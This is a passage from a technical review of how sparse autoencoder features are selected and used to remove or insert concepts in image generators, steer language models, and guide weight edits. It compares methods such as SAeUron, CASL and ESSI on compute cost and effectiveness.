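where m_i is the feature's average activation on pictures of the concept and γ is a negative number that sets the strength. With an average of 0.5, an activation of 4 and γ = −3, the new activation is −6. SAeUron makes this change only where the feature is more active than its overall average.

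The score ranks the features but doesn't determine how many to edit or how strongly. For styles, Cywiński and Deja got good results with the top feature and γ = −1 every time. For objects, they had to tune both settings separately. The best γ ranged from −1 for jellyfish to −30 for cats, and the number of features averaged 1.9.

Baker repeated this search on SDXL-Turbo with eight feature counts and seven strengths, generating 980 pictures for each of the 56 combinations. The total was 54,880 pictures and 250 quadrillion FLOPs per object. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, measured 0.68 seconds per picture for SDXL-Turbo and assumed a GPU price of $4 an hour. At those rates, generating the pictures one at a time would take over ten hours and cost about $42, though batching would be faster. The search is affordable for one object, but repeating it for hundreds would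 cost thousands of dollars.

CASL replaces the search over settings with training. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, learn a matrix W and a constant b that turn the SAE's activations z into an edit:

Δh = Wz + b

CASL adds Δh to the U-Net's activation and generates the edited picture. CLIP, a model that gives pictures and captions comparable vectors, then measures whether the picture changed in the intended direction, such as from "face" to "smiling face". A further term in the training loss penalises other changes. CASL selects the features with the largest weights in W.

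Each training step runs the generator and backpropagates through it. He et al. used 1,000 images per concept and report that this stage takes minutes on one A100 GPU once the SAE exists. Baker's version took 5,000 steps and 56.3 quadrillion FLOPs per object on SDXL-Turbo.

### How ESSI chooses the features

ESSI starts by generating one picture for each of 25 prompts, such as "a horse in the jungle", and storing the activations. SAM 3, a segmentation model that accepts text, then outlines the horse in each picture. A patch is a positive example if more than half of its pixels lie inside the outline, and a negative example otherwise. The 25 pictures provide 6,400 labelled patches.

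The positive and negative patches come from the same pictures, so they share a prompt, a style and a setting. They resemble the matched pairs used with language models, but here each pair is an object and its surroundings.

Baker then ranks the features with SAeUron's score but averages their activations only inside the outlines, so the background doesn't dilute the score. Suppose the horse in the example above fills a quarter of each picture and the rest is grass, where only a grass feature is active, with an activation of 12. Averaging over the whole picture would reduce the horse feature to 1.5 out of a total of 12, a share of 12.5% instead of 50%.

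ESSI next chooses how many of the top-ranked features to keep. It trains a probe to distinguish horse patches from background using all the features, and tests it on a held-out fifth of the pictures. It then looks for the smallest number of top-ranked features, up to 64, with which a probe reaches 95% of the first probe's accuracy.

A binary search finds this number without testing all 64 possibilities. If the full probe is 90% accurate, the target is 85.5%, and the search could go as follows:

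| Features tested | Accuracy | Result | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 89% | enough | 1–32 |
| 16 | 88% | enough | 1–16 |
| 8 | 86% | enough | 1–8 |
| 4 | 83% | too few | 5–8 |
| 6 | 85% | too few | 7–8 |
| 7 | 85.6% | enough | 7 |

The search keeps seven features after training six small probes. It assumes that accuracy never falls as features are added. If three features reached 86%, the search would miss them because it never tests three. It also tests only sets taken from the top of the ranking, so it could miss a smaller set that skips some high-ranked features.

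The 95% rule can be too lenient for small objects. If horses cover only 10% of the patches, a probe that always predicts "no horse" is right 90% of the time. If the full probe is 94% accurate, the target is 89.3%, so even a probe using one useless feature would pass. Measuring balanced accuracy instead would prevent this.

Labels, from a segmentation model or some other source, are hard to do without, because the most active features aren't necessarily the most useful. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on image classification in *Beyond Interpretability*. Amplifying all the active features in a picture raised CLIP's accuracy on a 100-class collection from 64.0% to 68.1%. Using the true labels of similar pictures to choose which features to amplify raised it to 85.4%. Another steering method that used the same labels reached 84.1%, so most of the gain probably came from the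 labels rather than the SAE.

### How ESSI sets the strength

For removal, ESSI uses SAeUron's rule but applies it wherever a selected feature is active. To choose γ, it trains another probe on the raw activations rather than on the SAE's features. This probe can still detect a horse through features that the edit doesn't change. ESSI applies the edit to the stored activations and looks for the weakest γ between 0 and −50 at which the probe still detects a horse in at most 5% of the horse patches where it detected one before.

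This search also halves the range at each step. If γ = −25 is strong enough, ESSI tries −12.5. If that is too weak, it tries −18.75, and so on. After 12 steps, the remaining range is about 0.01 wide. The search takes 104 billion FLOPs, far less than generating a single image.

For insertion, ESSI adds the decoder directions of the same features, each multiplied by the feature's average activation on the SAE's training data and by a common strength α. To put a horse into a picture of a bear, it adds the horse features' directions to the patches inside the bear's outline. It uses the smallest α, up to 50, at which a probe classifies at least 95% of those patches as horse. Instead of searching for α, a user can reverse the sign of the removal strength, so that γ = −10 becomes α = 10.

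### Does the object disappear?

Baker tested the methods on the 20 objects and 50 styles of UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing concepts from image generators. Each object-style pair had one prompt, such as "A Horses image in Fauvism style", for 1,000 prompts in total. SDXL-Turbo generated every picture in a single step with one fixed seed. For each object, Baker generated all 1,000 pictures again with that object's edit applied, so 50 pictures should lose their object and the other 950 should keep theirs.

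Baker used classifiers to evaluate the results and retrained them on SDXL-Turbo's images, because the benchmark's own style classifier was only 6% accurate on a sample of 100. Retraining raised its accuracy to 96%.

Besides SAeUron and CASL, the comparison includes two older probe-based selectors that Gurnee and colleagues had used on language models. Adaptive thresholding repeatedly drops the features with the smallest weights. Optimal sparse probing (OSP) looks for the best set of a given size. It trains a classifier on one set of features, which gives a limit on how well any other set could do, and an optimisation program uses these limits to choose the next set to try. Baker restricted OSP to 50 candidate features and at most eight in the final set.

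In the next table, "removed" is the share of target pictures that lost their object. The mean is the average of that share and the share of other pictures that kept their object. The searched strengths come from trial images.

| Method | Removed, automatic strength | Mean | Removed, searched strength | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 67.6% | 0.833 | 82.7% | 0.911 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 66.8% | 0.830 | 69.4% | 0.845 |
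| OSP | 67.8% | 0.830 | 61.5% | 0.804 |
| SAeUron | 72.2% | 0.850 | 93.7% | 0.960 |
| CASL | 28.5% | 0.503 | 19.1% | 0.502 |

Making no edit would give a mean of about 0.5, so ESSI's 0.833 is roughly two thirds of the way from no edit to a perfect one. All the methods except CASL preserved the objects in at least 97.8% of the other pictures and the style in at least 96.6%. The errors come almost entirely from the target object, which often stays in the picture.

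With automatic strength, ESSI's results varied widely between objects, which its average doesn't show. It removed butterflies, frogs and waterfalls perfectly, but hardly affected birds, the sea or humans.

For birds, the selected features were good but the removal strength was wrong. Reversing the automatic strength inserted nothing, so γ must have been 0. Switching the features off was evidently enough to stop the probe from detecting birds, but nearly all the finished pictures still showed them. With a strength found by search, the same features gave a mean of 0.995. The probe checks only one block, so it can't detect when later blocks or the prompt restore the object.

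For humans, ESSI's mean was 0.510 at either strength, while SAeUron reached 0.913 and 0.869. ESSI's edit barely changed the pictures, so the method seems to have picked the wrong features or too few here.

ESSI trails SAeUron overall because of very few objects. With automatic strength, ESSI would be slightly ahead if flowers and humans were excluded. With searched strength, the gap comes almost entirely from flowers, humans and architecture. With only 20 objects and one seed, the difference between 0.833 and 0.850 is too small to rank the methods. The gap between 0.911 and 0.960 is larger, but another set of objects could easily change it.

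SAeUron's automatic result still depends on trial images, because Baker replaced only the strength and kept the number of features that the search with trial images had found. It is therefore unclear how well SAeUron's ranking would do without any trial images, or how much of ESSI's performance comes from the outlines.

CASL's scores are weak evidence of how well it works in the settings it was designed for. He et al. tested it mainly on models that generate faces, churches or dogs, using about 50 denoising steps (though Baker describes the original model as Stable Diffusion 1.5). Baker applied it to 20 varied objects in a one-step model, and removed concepts by reversing edits trained to add them. He et al. didn't specify the learning rate or the number of training steps, and Baker tried many combinations, but none worked well.

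### Does the object appear?

For insertion, Baker used one base picture of each object and tried to add every other object to it, which makes 19 edits per concept. The measure is the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR), introduced by He and colleagues:

EPR = average change in the target object's score / average change in the other objects' scores

The scores are the classifier's raw outputs, before it turns them into probabilities. If an edit changes the horse score by 6 and the other 19 scores by 3 on average, the EPR is 2. An edit that affects all objects equally has an EPR of 1.

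| Method | Automatic insertion strength | Reversed automatic removal strength | Reversed searched removal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 1.99 | 1.57 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 2.48 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| OSP | 1.86 | 1.41 | 1.88 |
| SAeUron | 2.59 | 1.40 | 2.48 |
| CASL | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

ESSI has the highest value in the table, but only when its strength is set using trial images. Without trial images, adaptive thresholding is the better choice for insertion, with 2.48 compared with 1.99 for ESSI.

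A high EPR doesn't show that the object appeared. The formula counts changes in either direction, so making a picture look less like a horse counts as much as making it look more like one. It also doesn't account for the size of the edit. He et al. found that strengthening a single-feature edit changed the target and the other attributes in nearly the same proportion, which left the ratio about the same. A barely visible edit could therefore score well. The share of edited pictures in which a classifier recognises the new object would be a more useful measure.

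CASL scored low partly because some of its edits did nothing. Each edit is proportional to the selected feature's activation, so it has no effect where that feature is inactive. At the block used for the other methods, CASL's EPR was zero for 13 of the 20 objects.

### How large is the saving?

| Procedure | FLOPs per concept | Saving over SAeUron | Mean for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI, automatic strength | 27.9 trillion | about 9,000 times | 0.833 |
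| ESSI, searched strength | 30.6 quadrillion | about 8 times | 0.911 |
| CASL, searched strength | 78.6 quadrillion | about 3 times | 0.502 |
| SAeUron | 250 quadrillion | – | 0.960 |

The 9,000-fold reduction in computation applies to selecting the features. The mean of 0.911 also requires searching for the strength, which takes 6,860 trial images and about 1,100 times as much computation as the selection. A user who wants the better removal result therefore reduces computation by a factor of about eight.

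The compute reported for ESSI also looks too low. Dividing the strength search's compute by its 6,860 pictures gives about 4.5 trillion FLOPs per picture. At that rate, ESSI's 25 pictures would take 112 trillion, four times the reported total for the whole selection. Baker doesn't break the total down, so it may leave out some of the work of generating or segmenting the pictures. Adding all 112 trillion would still leave a compute saving of about 1,800 times.

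Someone who wants only one concept would save even less, because ESSI's ranking also needs pictures of other concepts for comparison. Generating all 500 pictures used for the 20 objects would take about 2.3 quadrillion FLOPs, reducing the saving to around 110 times. A user could probably use fewer comparison pictures. Adaptive thresholding and OSP don't need any pictures of other concepts, because they compare only the object and background within the concept's own pictures.

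However, the search for SAeUron is unusually thorough. With a tenth as many pictures per setting, its compute would fall to 25 quadrillion, and that of ESSI with a searched strength would fall to about 3 quadrillion. Baker didn't test how few pictures are enough.

Most of the saving in compute comes from avoiding trial images, not from anything specific to ESSI. ESSI and adaptive thresholding each take 27.8 trillion FLOPs to select features, and OSP takes 27.9 trillion. With automatic strength, adaptive thresholding and OSP both score within 0.003 of ESSI for removal. ESSI and adaptive thresholding have identical results on every measure for nine of the 20 objects, so they evidently chose the same features for those objects.

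Baker reports that ESSI is slightly but consistently better than these two methods at removal. When strengths are chosen by search, ESSI has a higher mean at all four U-Net blocks. But at the main block, its lead over adaptive thresholding comes from bears, the sea, towers and trees, and it does much worse on flowers. When strengths are set automatically, both older methods beat ESSI at the other three blocks.

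Trial images don't guarantee a better strength either. OSP did worse with the searched strengths (0.804) than with the automatic ones (0.830). The search tried only seven strengths, down to −30, while the automatic method could go to −50. The search also used the benchmark's original object classifier and different prompts from the final test.

For a service that generates many pictures, running the edit may cost more than selecting the features. Xiahou and colleagues report that SAeUron's edit adds 73.3% to the generation time on SDXL-Turbo, although Cywiński and Deja reported 10% on their own model. At the higher figure and $4 an hour, the edit costs about $560 per million pictures, so it matches the $42 cost of the search after 75,000 pictures. ESSI's removal also runs an SAE for every picture, so it probably costs a similar amount to run. Xiahou and colleagues avoid this cost by training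 one block of the U-Net to reproduce the edited output without the SAE.

### Choosing the block and outlining the concept

ESSI doesn't determine which block of the U-Net to edit. Baker used the last block before the network's narrowest point because it had performed best in preliminary tests. With automatic strength, ESSI's mean was 0.833 there, compared with 0.694 to 0.800 at the other three. A user with a new model would first have to find the right block, and comparing blocks by their finished pictures would require trial images again. Existing knowledge of the blocks can narrow the choice. Surkov and colleagues found that one block mainly affects composition, another adds details and a third controls colour and style.

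ESSI also depends on its segmentation model, SAM 3. If SAM 3 misses a horse in a picture, ESSI treats the whole picture as background and trains the probes on wrong labels. Surkov and colleagues had used an earlier version of the model to pick features, but they checked the pictures and outlines by hand and kept only 296 of 450 examples. Some of the rejected examples had faulty pictures rather than faulty outlines. SAM 3 may be more reliable, but ESSI has no manual check.

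A style covers the whole picture, and so may a mood, which leaves no background patches for comparison. SAeUron can handle styles because its score compares whole pictures. Another option is to train the SAE with labels, as ClasSAE does. *SAEmnesia* (2025) applies supervised training to SAEs for diffusion models, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) trains the SAE to separate its activation patterns by concept. Both approaches should make the features easier to find, but they require a new SAE, whereas ESSI works with an existing one.

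## Do the features found change the output as intended?

The features that a search finds often fail to change the output as intended. A feature can be active on every text about horses and still not make the model write about horses when a user amplifies it. Arad and colleagues developed a quick test that identifies many features that won't work. But even the features that pass it steer the model much less reliably than a prompt that tells it what to write about.

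### Input features and output features

An input feature detects a pattern in the text that the model is reading. An output feature makes particular tokens more likely to come next. To tell them apart, Arad and colleagues take the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most according to vocabulary projection. They then compare this list, ℓ, with the tokens that activate the feature:

S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

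Here T contains the most strongly activating token from each of 20 to 100 sentences on Neuronpedia. If 41 of 50 such tokens are also in ℓ, the input score is 0.82.

The "primary" feature from the first section has an input score of 0.82. It is active on forms of the word "primary", and vocabulary projection lists the same word, so both methods would give it the same name. But strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". At medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher. Arad and colleagues count the text about a teacher as no effect, though it may be a weaker version of the same association.

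The "hair" feature has an input score of 0, so none of the tokens that activate it are in its list. Yet it was the one that steered well, and a search through names based on activating texts could easily have missed it. A feature that detects something can still score 0, for example if it is active on "mare" and promotes "gallop".

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features typically matched their input but had almost no effect on the output. In the last third, they promoted their listed tokens but were active on different tokens. Features in between scored low on both measures.

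A few features scored high on both, but these may be less useful for steering than you would expect from their scores, because they tend to promote words that follow the one in their name. Amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model write about lenses, and amplifying one for "entered" made it insert "into" throughout the sentence.

### How the output score works

The output score measures how strongly a feature promotes the tokens in its list. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature amplified by a steering factor of 10. Among the 20 listed tokens, the method takes the one that ranks highest in the model's predictions and computes

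P = (1 − r / |V|) · p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the difference that amplification makes:

S_out = P(feature amplified) − P(feature not amplified)

With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and made-up probabilities, the two features might score as follows.

| Feature | Not amplified | Amplified | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
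| Hair | rank 400, p = 0.0001, P = 0.00006 | rank 1, p = 0.6, P = 0.5994 | 0.599 |
| Primary | rank 500, p = 0.0001, P = 0.00005 | rank 200, p = 0.0004, P = 0.00032 | 0.0003 |

The real scores were 0.808 for "hair" and 0.000005 for "primary".

Without amplification, P is close to zero because a neutral prompt makes no particular topic likely. Arad and colleagues therefore leave this value out, so each feature needs only one forward pass. The test requires no examples of the concept, since the expected tokens come from the model's weights. A user looking for horse features still has to find candidates, for example by searching the lists for "horse".

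The rank has almost no influence on the score. A token with a probability of 1% can't rank lower than 100th, because it and the tokens above it would then have a total probability of more than 100%. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so the first factor, which depends on the rank, is above 0.999 for such a token. A score of 0.01 therefore means that one of the 20 tokens has about a 1% chance of coming next.

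Scoring a feature took 6 seconds on an A40 GPU. At that speed, the 19 Eiffel Tower features would take under two minutes, and a dictionary of 16,384 features about 27 hours. A more efficient program could probably be much faster, because running five tokens through a 9-billion-parameter model takes only about 90 billion FLOPs, which an A40 can do in a fraction of a second.

Like TokenChange, the test can miss an effect that appears only in certain contexts, especially because it uses a single prompt. It also uses one high strength, so the text may be unreadable even when the score is high.

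### From the next word to whole texts

To test whether the output score predicts steering, Arad and colleagues had the models continue 50 neutral openings by up to 20 tokens and counted the listed tokens in each continuation. For each feature, they chose a steering strength that balanced this count against fluency. The continuations contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9.

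A threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by around 0.4. Removing the same number at random made no significant difference. The filter also raised the average among late-layer features alone, from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4, so its effect doesn't come only from selecting late layers.

This test is partly circular because the output score and the count both depend on the same list of tokens. A stricter test would check whether the text is about the concept in the feature's name.

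### Steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides that stricter test. It compares many ways of making a model include a concept in its answers. The concepts are descriptions of SAE features, 500 for each layer studied. For every concept, the model answers ten instructions, five to choose the steering strength and five to test it. The scoring works as in the Eiffel Tower experiment, with a maximum of 2, so a method scores well only if the answers include the concept, follow the instruction and are fluent.

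Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE part on Gemma 2 9B with 1,000 concept-feature pairs. They compared their results with the scores Wu and colleagues reported for other methods.

| Method | Scores from | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Wu and colleagues | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
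| Difference in means | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | Wu and colleagues | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| SAE, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | Arad and colleagues | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

LoRA fine-tunes a small set of extra weights, LoReFT trains small changes to the activations, and ReFT-r1 learns one steering direction per concept. All three need training data for each concept. Prompting puts an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request.

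Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement from choosing better features. They compare their filtered results with the SAE scores reported by Wu and colleagues, 0.191 and 0.140. Compared with their own unfiltered runs, filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the total increase over Wu and colleagues' score appeared when they reran the experiment without filtering.

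Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain why their unfiltered scores were higher. The cause may also affect the other methods, which they didn't rerun. At layer 31, their filtered features scored higher than ReFT-r1, but their unfiltered features also came close to it. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that SAE steering is better there. At layer 20, they report that SAE steering reached 90.7% of the best comparable method's score, which matches a comparison with LoRA. Compared with ReFT-r1, the figure would be 87%.

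The filtered average also covers fewer concepts. Arad and colleagues don't report how many passed, but the averages set an upper limit. If a share f of the concepts passed at layer 20, where the filtered average is 0.546, they contribute 0.546 f to the unfiltered average of 0.293. The other concepts can't have negative scores, so 0.546 f can't exceed 0.293. At most 54% of the concepts therefore passed at layer 20, and by the same reasoning at most 82% passed at layer 31, though the real shares could be much lower.

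The experiment started with one feature per concept and dropped the weak features without looking for replacements, so the filtering doesn't help a user whose concept was removed. A more useful experiment would test whether the output score can pick the best of several features for the same concept, such as the 19 for the Eiffel Tower.

Choosing features with labelled examples didn't help either. Wu and colleagues picked the feature whose activation best separated texts with the concept from texts without it, but the scores barely changed. This supports Arad and colleagues' argument that what activates a feature is a poor guide to steering.

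Labelled examples are also cheap. Wu and colleagues used 144 per concept, and a language model wrote them for less than $0.00006 each, or under a cent per concept. Not needing labelled data therefore saves little money for concepts that a language model can write about on request.

### Do better-named features steer better?

An SAE with better feature names is only slightly more likely to be good for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B, using five SAE types and six sparsity levels. For each SAE, a language model described 1,000 features and used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. Wang and colleagues then steered with 100 of these features and scored the answers as in AxBench.

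The two sets of scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.298, which means that the SAE with the better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of SAE pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and slightly negative for those with 500 or more. However, each sparsity level included only 15 SAEs.

These figures compare whole SAEs, so they can help someone choose an SAE but not a feature within it. For individual features, the best evidence so far is that Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores.

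Wang and colleagues also propose a different way to choose features. It measures how much amplifying a feature changes the probabilities of the k most likely next tokens:

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j, summed over the k most likely tokens

ΔC_k = C_k(feature amplified) − C_k(feature not amplified)

With k = 2 and probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, C_k is 1.96. If amplification changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.1, C_k falls to 1.33, a change of −0.63.

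C_k can rise even when the model is almost certain of the next token, although Wang and colleagues interpret a lower C_k as greater confidence. For example, it rises to 3.46 if the probabilities become 0.98 and 0.001. This matters little here because they select the features with the largest changes in either direction. A more serious limitation is that the method doesn't account for which tokens become more likely. A feature that makes the model repeat "the" could rank as high as one that promotes "horse", so the user also needs to know what each feature promotes.

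| Features used for steering | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by ΔC_k | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The middle row is good evidence for the output score. On SAEs that Arad and colleagues hadn't used, filtering by this score improved steering by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8 over the same team's unfiltered results.

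The advantage of ΔC_k over the output score is less certain. It is 41%, 37% and 13% by these averages, but Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52%, perhaps because they averaged the percentage gains of individual SAEs. They also grouped the features by the size of ΔC_k, tried steering with several groups and kept the best one for each SAE. This selection requires steering trials and probably makes the gain look larger than it would be on new features.

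Wang and colleagues conclude that good names matter even less among the features that steer best, because the naming score was almost uncorrelated (−0.07) with the improvement from selection. But they measured that improvement as a percentage, and an SAE that steers well without selection has less room for a large percentage gain. The result therefore doesn't show whether well-named features steer better after selection.

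### Does a feature have the same effect every time?

Every edit with a feature pushes the activation along the same decoder direction, but later layers can turn that push into different changes in the output. Image generators have a similar problem, which is one reason the object remained in about a third of the pictures when ESSI set the edit strength automatically.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how consistent the effects are in Gemma 2 2B. They ablated each feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded the change Δ in the logits of all tokens. They then calculated the average similarity between the changes in different contexts:

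C = average of cos(Δ_i, Δ_k) over all pairs of contexts i and k

If ablating a feature lowers only the logit for "France", by 2 in one context and by 4 in another, the cosine between the two logit changes is 1 because they differ only in size. If it lowers only the logit for "apple" in one context and only the logit for "car" in the other, the cosine is 0.

Hoang and colleagues expected the result to depend on what a feature does. Value-like features relate to a stored fact, such as the country a city is in. Pointer-like features help with an operation on the prompt, such as finding an earlier word and copying it. They looked for a single direction shared by the effects, and also for weaker patterns in which the effects vary but stay within a few directions.

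| Features | Number analysed | One shared direction | A few directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, three types of SAE | 239 | 3 | 3 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |

Hardly any feature had a consistent effect on the output. The effects of value-like features at least stayed within a few directions in 14% to 36% of cases, while those of pointer-like features almost never did.

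The pointer-like features still affected the model's output. In one task, the model had to find trigger words in a prompt and give the label that earlier examples had assigned to them. Ablating nine features of the TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine others with similar activations left it at 94% on average. A user can therefore disable an ability by removing pointer-like features, even though they would be useless for steering towards a particular answer. For example, copying "apple" and copying "car" require different output tokens, which no single direction can promote.

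This is a strict standard for steering, though. A good horse feature might promote "pony" in one sentence and "saddle" in another. Its effects would count as inconsistent, but they would satisfy a user who wanted text about horses. Hoang and colleagues also studied only layer 12 of 26, while Arad and colleagues found most of the features with high output scores in the last third of the model. Features in later layers may have more consistent effects.

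### Adding similar features

Steering with one feature may fail because the SAE has split the concept across several. For example, a large dictionary might split the concept of horses into separate features for racehorses, ponies and riding. Many methods therefore score the features using positive and negative examples of the concept, then steer with the top 100 or more.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that the top-scoring features aren't always the best set. Using more features improved steering at first, but the benefit then levelled off or reversed. They also tested 32 sets that kept the top 50 features but replaced the next 50 with a random selection from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets did better than the original top 100, although a few would probably do so by luck.

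Their method goes down the ranking and adds each feature's nearest neighbours (the features with the most similar decoder directions) from a larger pool of candidates until the set reaches the chosen size. It multiplies each neighbour's strength by the neighbour's highest cosine with any of the top-ranked features in the set, so a neighbour whose highest cosine is 0.4 gets 0.4 times the usual strength.

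Liu and colleagues added this step to four existing selection methods and tested them on two models and three tasks. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, but in 21 it rose by no more than 2.2 percentage points. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was in making Llama 2 7B produce less toxic text. Liu and colleagues marked differences as significant at p < 0.1, which is lenient for so many comparisons. Still, a gain in every comparison is unlikely to be luck, and choosing similar features worked better than adding random ones from the same pool.

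The neighbours often have little to do with the original feature, at least according to their Neuronpedia descriptions. A feature for medical test results had a neighbour for punctuation marks, with a cosine of 0.44. A feature for anger had a more closely related neighbour, for profanity, but their cosine was only 0.20. Either the descriptions are poor or similar directions often represent different concepts. Either way, a user should check the effect of each neighbour before including it.

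### Are simpler directions better?

The argument against SAE steering is that labelled examples can produce a steering direction without an SAE. Wu and colleagues found that even difference in means, which subtracts one average activation from another, worked better than an SAE feature in both of the Gemma 2 9B layers they tested.

The results change when the SAE method uses labels and many features. Liu and colleagues compared difference in means with their four SAE methods on the same tasks. The table shows success rates in percent, and its SAE figures are for the best of the four methods after adding neighbours.

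| Task | Llama 2 7B, means | Llama 2 7B, SAE | Gemma 2 2B, means | Gemma 2 2B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between the prompt and learned facts | 63.6 | 71.3 | 60.3 | 60.1 |
| Sentiment | 45.0 | 66.9 | 42.5 | 50.5 |
| Less toxic text | 67.9 | 85.3 | 70.8 | 75.5 |

Taking the best of four methods favours the SAE, but most of the gaps are too large for that to explain. An SAE can evidently improve a direction built from labelled examples by leaving out irrelevant differences. This benefit is separate from finding features without labels, where SAE steering has done worst.

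A more basic objection is that models may not be especially sensitive to SAE directions. In one preliminary experiment, researchers changed the activations of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B in an early layer and measured the response near the end of the model. The concepts tested were the language of a text, the programming language of code, and gender. Difference-in-means directions, computed from 30 matched prompts on each side, had a strong effect even when the change was small. SAE directions needed much larger changes and in most cases behaved like random directions.

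This result is limited evidence against steering. The experiment used early layers, where Arad and colleagues found mostly input features with almost no effect on the output. Its features were either active on the prompt or chosen at random, not selected for a strong effect. The random directions were differences between activations on real texts, so they probably contained some meaningful content. Each test also changed only one feature, while switching a text from English to Mandarin may require changing many. Repeating the experiment with high-scoring output features in a later layer would be a fairer test.

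Other evidence suggests that training an SAE may add less than expected. Hoang and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs with randomly set, frozen encoders and decoders did about as well at editing as fully trained ones. If that holds more widely, part of the success of SAE editing may come simply from having many directions to choose from.

### Using SAEs to change the weights

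SAE features can also guide permanent changes to a model's weights. In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) tried this to improve Gemma 3 4B at mathematics. They fine-tuned the model on 3,865 number theory problems, then subtracted the old weights from the new ones to get ΔW, the total change from training.

They used the SAE to decide which layers should receive the change. For each feature, they calculated the ratio of its average activation on number theory to its average on other subjects. They then added 0.8 ΔW to the 14 of 34 layers that had a feature with a ratio of at least 4. For comparison, they filtered ΔW through the decoder directions of the relevant features and added only what remained.

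| Change to the weights | Number theory accuracy | Subjects significantly improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | – |
| ΔW in all layers | 30.0% | 0 of 7 |
| Filtered ΔW in the selected layers | 33.9% | 0 of 7 |
| Unfiltered ΔW in the selected layers | 39.4% | 5 of 7 |

Filtering kept at most 3.5% of ΔW by overall size, and a dictionary 16 times larger didn't solve the problem. Lei and colleagues conclude that SAEs are useful for diagnosing where to edit but not for making the edit. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between directions that describe activations and changes to weights.

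The loss by itself is weak evidence for that explanation. Any small set of directions would keep only a little of a large matrix, so the researchers would need to compare the SAE's directions with random ones. The result also doesn't show that activation steering fails, because that is a different kind of edit.

The method plausibly helps choose layers, but the evidence is not conclusive. A hand-picked block of middle layers also significantly improved performance on number theory and two other subjects. When Lei and colleagues raised the required ratio from 4 to 4.5, which left 11 layers, the significant improvements disappeared. Anyone applying the method to another subject might have to try several thresholds for this ratio.

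SAE directions worked better for editing weights in a much simpler setting. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, edited the last layer of image classifiers, which turns the final activation into a score for each class. To suppress a feature, the method changes the weight w_ij, which connects number j of the activation to class i, as follows:

w′_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 − α |c_j|)

Here c_j is entry j of the feature's decoder direction and α is the strength. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the feature.

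Suppose an image has the activation (2, 4), and the weights for "church" are 3 and 1. The score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. If the church feature's direction is (0.5, 0.1), then α = 1 reduces the weights to 1.5 and 0.9 and the score to 6.6. At α = 2 the first weight is zero and the score is 3.2, and at α = 10 the score reaches zero. Flovik uses the α at which the score reaches zero to measure how much a prediction depends on the feature, with a lower α meaning greater dependence.

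Flovik used class labels to find the features with the strongest average activation on each class. Suppressing the church feature in ResNet-18, a small classifier with ten classes, reduced the model's accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. Given a picture with both a church and a golf ball, the edited model classified it as "golf ball" instead of "church". The method also worked on a vision transformer, a different type of network. On a dataset with 100 classes, the side effects were still limited but larger.

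However, removing a whole class is an easy test. Ordinary SAE steering and ROME, an existing method for editing weights, did about as well, and deleting the "church" output would have the same effect. The advantage over steering is that the edited classifier runs without the SAE, so the edit adds no computation at run time.

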